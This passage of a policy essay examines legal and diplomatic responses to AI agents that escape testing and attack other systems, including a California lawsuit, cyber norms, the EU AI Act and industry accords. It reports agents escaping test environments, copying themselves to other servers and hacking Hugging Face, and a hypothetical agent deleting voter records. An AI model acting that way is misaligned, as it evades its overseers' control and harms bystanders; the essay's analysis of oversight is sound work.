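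Each company could also blame the other's agent. Courts have dealt with similar problems before. When several factories pollute one river, for example, a court can hold each polluter responsible for its share of the damage. To do the same with agents, a court would first have to know who operates each one.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, and neither requires the state to show that OpenAI wanted the attack.

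California brings one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other people's systems. The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

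California mainly argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state sued. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

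The most worrying allegation is that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In the self-replication tests described earlier, an agent could copy itself to another server in less than an hour.

An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The objection to being singled out is fair, but the labs' awareness of the challenge also supports the state's view that the danger was foreseeable. By late November, no court had ruled on either claim.

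California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The total depends on what counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 for 80 incidents, but $88 million if the court counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered. California has also asked for the profits from any misconduct and for an injunction, which might matter more than the money if it required OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

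The order would bind only OpenAI. But if the nuisance claim succeeds, it could be a useful precedent for fights between agents, because such a claim depends more on the harm to the public than on which agent started the fight. Other states are also following the incident, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand for information about it.

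### What states have promised one another

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all its members to follow them. Two of these norms are relevant to conflict between AI agents, as is a third proposed outside the UN in 2017 by the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other specialists. The third norm would protect the "public core" of the internet, which includes routing, the domain name system, the cryptography that proves identities online, and the cables.

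| Norm | What it forbids | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure (UN) | Cyber activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages or impairs critical infrastructure | States, including through groups they knowingly support |
| Use of territory (UN) | Knowingly letting one's territory be used for internationally wrongful cyber acts | States |
| Public core (Global Commission) | Intentionally and substantially damaging the core's general availability or integrity, or knowingly allowing this | States and everyone else |

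None of the three is legally binding, although some of what they forbid is already illegal under other rules. The public core norm comes closest to covering conflict between AI systems, because it protects the shared services regardless of who is fighting or why. But it covers only intentional damage. If agents overloaded the domain name system while trying to reach each other's servers, neither they nor their operators would clearly be breaking the norm.

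The Global Commission also proposed that nobody should take over the public's devices for botnets. This rule may fit conflict between rival agents better, because an agent competing for machines would break it as soon as it took one over, even if it did no further damage.

All of these norms are hard to apply to an agent that nobody admits to running. To show that a state broke the norm on critical infrastructure, the victim must link the agent to that state. The norm on territory looks more promising because the country hosting the hijacked servers is usually easier to identify than the agent's operator. But that norm applies to an "internationally wrongful act", which on a strict reading only a state can commit, so it may not cover an attack by an ownerless agent.

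A less well-known norm from the same UN list avoids this problem. Under it, a state should respond to appropriate requests to stop malicious activity from its territory against another state's critical infrastructure. The victim doesn't have to say who is behind the activity. In the earlier example of the criminal's agent in country A's power company, A could ask B to examine the server instead of attacking it. B isn't expected to have noticed the agent already, since a follow-up UN report in 2021 made clear that states need not monitor everything on their networks.

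Government help works best if the agent is in one or two cooperative countries. If it has copies in 40 countries, the victim needs help from all 40 governments, and a copy in any country that refuses can spread again.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's penalties are likely to reach.

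The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

Some lawyers think the act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased research model, so this exemption could decide the case. But the act also requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. It would be odd if that duty began only after development ended. Still,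 the lawyers' reading isn't absurd, and a court may have to settle the question.

Even on the European Commission's most favourable reading, the EU AI Act mostly regulates each provider separately. A provider might have to consider how its model behaves around other companies' agents, but the act has no procedure for stopping a fight between two agents. It also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the agents that states build to attack each other.

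### Voluntary promises in 2026

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator
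- an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's most relevant promise, which is to ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The promise would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not hacking that an agent's operator intended. Even if all the companies kept their promises, criminals could still use open-weight models to fight over hijacked servers.

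Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or set method of testing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their boards' committees aim to review compliance by that same day, so the first reviews may have little to measure against. Still, the companies' staff and auditors will be looking for unintended hacking, which went unnoticed for months in several cases this year.

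The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could help in a fight between agents, because a company would learn that the trouble on its network came from another company's agent and wasn't a deliberate attack. However, the signers promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The absence of the United States and China limits the value of the alerts, because they are the two countries most likely to misread each other.

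Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) describes no rules that already apply. The UN's cyber norms suggest that governments can agree on general principles fairly quickly and then spend years disagreeing about what those principles require.

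### Hotlines and a ban on automatic retaliation

At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China reached an agreement that bears more directly on escalation. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. The White House statement appears in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a matching Chinese statement. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

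According to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, neither side explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it when the agreement was announced. An official who gets a call about an attack from a Chinese server needs to know whom to ask for the server's records, and the caller needs to know that somebody will answer at any hour.

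In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a channel built for nuclear warnings to cover cyber incidents, and in October 2016 American officials used it to warn Moscow about interfering in the US election. Russia could simply deny the accusation. A hotline is probably more useful when the same AI agent harms both governments, or when one of them has lost control of its own agent, because then both have a reason to tell the truth.

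A hotline would work best alongside a ban on automatic retaliation, because a call comes too late if software has already hit back. The ban would still allow software to block intruders. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* mentions an encouraging parallel: nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they want to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

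A ban on automatic cyber counter-attacks would be hard to verify, since removing the capability might mean changing a single line of code. But retaliation is rarely urgent, so most states could adopt the ban even if their rivals cheated. The exception is a small state that wants a cyber "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically in case nobody is left to give the order.

### Containing military agents

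Dubber and Lazar think a ban on building military cyber agents would fail. Cyber weapons are cheap and deniable and give small countries unusual leverage. No state would want to show its exploits to an inspector, who could tell others how to block them. Software also spreads more easily than uranium. After a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, criminals soon used them. Dubber and Lazar also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent and lead governments to spend less on defence.

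The first of three proposals is counter-proliferation, which means keeping AI agents away from people who would misuse them. States should not leak one another's cyber weapons or give agents to proxy groups that lack the discipline to control them. Researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models that can carry out whole attacks. This would limit how many parties could join a conflict, but it may come rather late, since open-weight models can already do much of the work of an attack.

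Dubber and Lazar's second proposal is defensive research. They want tools that detect unusual behaviour in the control systems of power stations and waterworks, and monitor large networks for signs of an agent slowly copying itself. Decoys could lure pieces of the agent into isolated machines where researchers could study them, and corrupted data might make the agent malfunction.

Finally, operators of essential services should divide their networks into separate parts, keep manual controls and hold important records on paper. Paper records help only if they are printed before an attack. In Dubber and Lazar's example, an agent learns that an electoral commission prints its voter lists a week before the election, so it deletes the electronic copies eight days before.

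This last proposal is the best protection for bystanders because it helps even if every attempt to prevent the fight fails. A hospital with paper records can keep treating patients whichever agent wins. The measures aren't new, as Dubber and Lazar acknowledge, and many operators have put them off because they cost money.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei wants to reduce the danger earlier, by slowing the development of more capable models. Amodei's September essay, which forecast a takeover of the internet, lays out a three-step plan. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the sort of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with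 authoritarian governments.

The evaluators might well have helped in OpenAI's case, since an outsider with less interest in finishing the run might have disagreed with the on-call staff who let it continue in June. An evaluator inside one company would see only that company's side of a fight, but evaluators at two companies could share what they saw if their contracts allowed it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed turning much of this into American law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, and a regulator could block a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build more capable AI.

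The second step could be illegal in the United States without government help. American antitrust law usually prohibits agreements between competitors to restrict output, whatever their purpose, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Amodei therefore suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from joint safety testing.

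To limit conflict between their agents, the companies could agree on how the agents identify themselves, report faults and settle disputes. They may not need to agree on how fast to develop AI. Holland & Knight distinguishes a promise to slow down together from joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable, and rules for agents seem closer to the research. But if the rules also divided up customers or markets, the companies could again face antitrust trouble.

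Critics suspect the motives behind the plan. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would keep out new competitors, and objects that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These are good reasons to have a public body choose and pay the evaluators, but they don't show that evaluators would be useless.

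### Cheats, outsiders and slower defenders

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has slowed down. Anthropic delayed its next large training run from November to January, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin. Evaluators embedded in the company could check the delay, but they couldn't check what a foreign military was doing, and the military has a stronger reason to hide it.

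A country or company may also gain by staying out of an agreement. David Sacks, a critic of Amodei's approach, wrote on X that a regulator would create long queues for testing and put the United States at a disadvantage, because China wouldn't accept the same constraints (Fortune, 2026). Trump has refused to slow down. China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back and shut it out of global AI governance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

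How much outsiders gain from an agreement depends on what its members give up. A state gives up little by promising not to attack the domain name system, because it needs the system too, but a company gives up much more if it stops improving its models. If the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, a one-year pause by only the leading companies could erase their lead. It might also make conflict more likely, since rapid shifts in power are one reason rivals fight. A slowdown that included all the main rivals would make conflict less likely.

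Rules can also slow defenders. If a regulator holds back a model for three months, hospitals and software companies can't use it to find flaws during that time, while attackers keep using whatever they have. In an experiment, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones but lets security work continue, which avoids part of this problem. It has also held back general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, which keeps many defenders from using them. Giving hospitals and the maintainers of widely used software early access would reduce the problem, although each additional user increases the risk that the model leaks.
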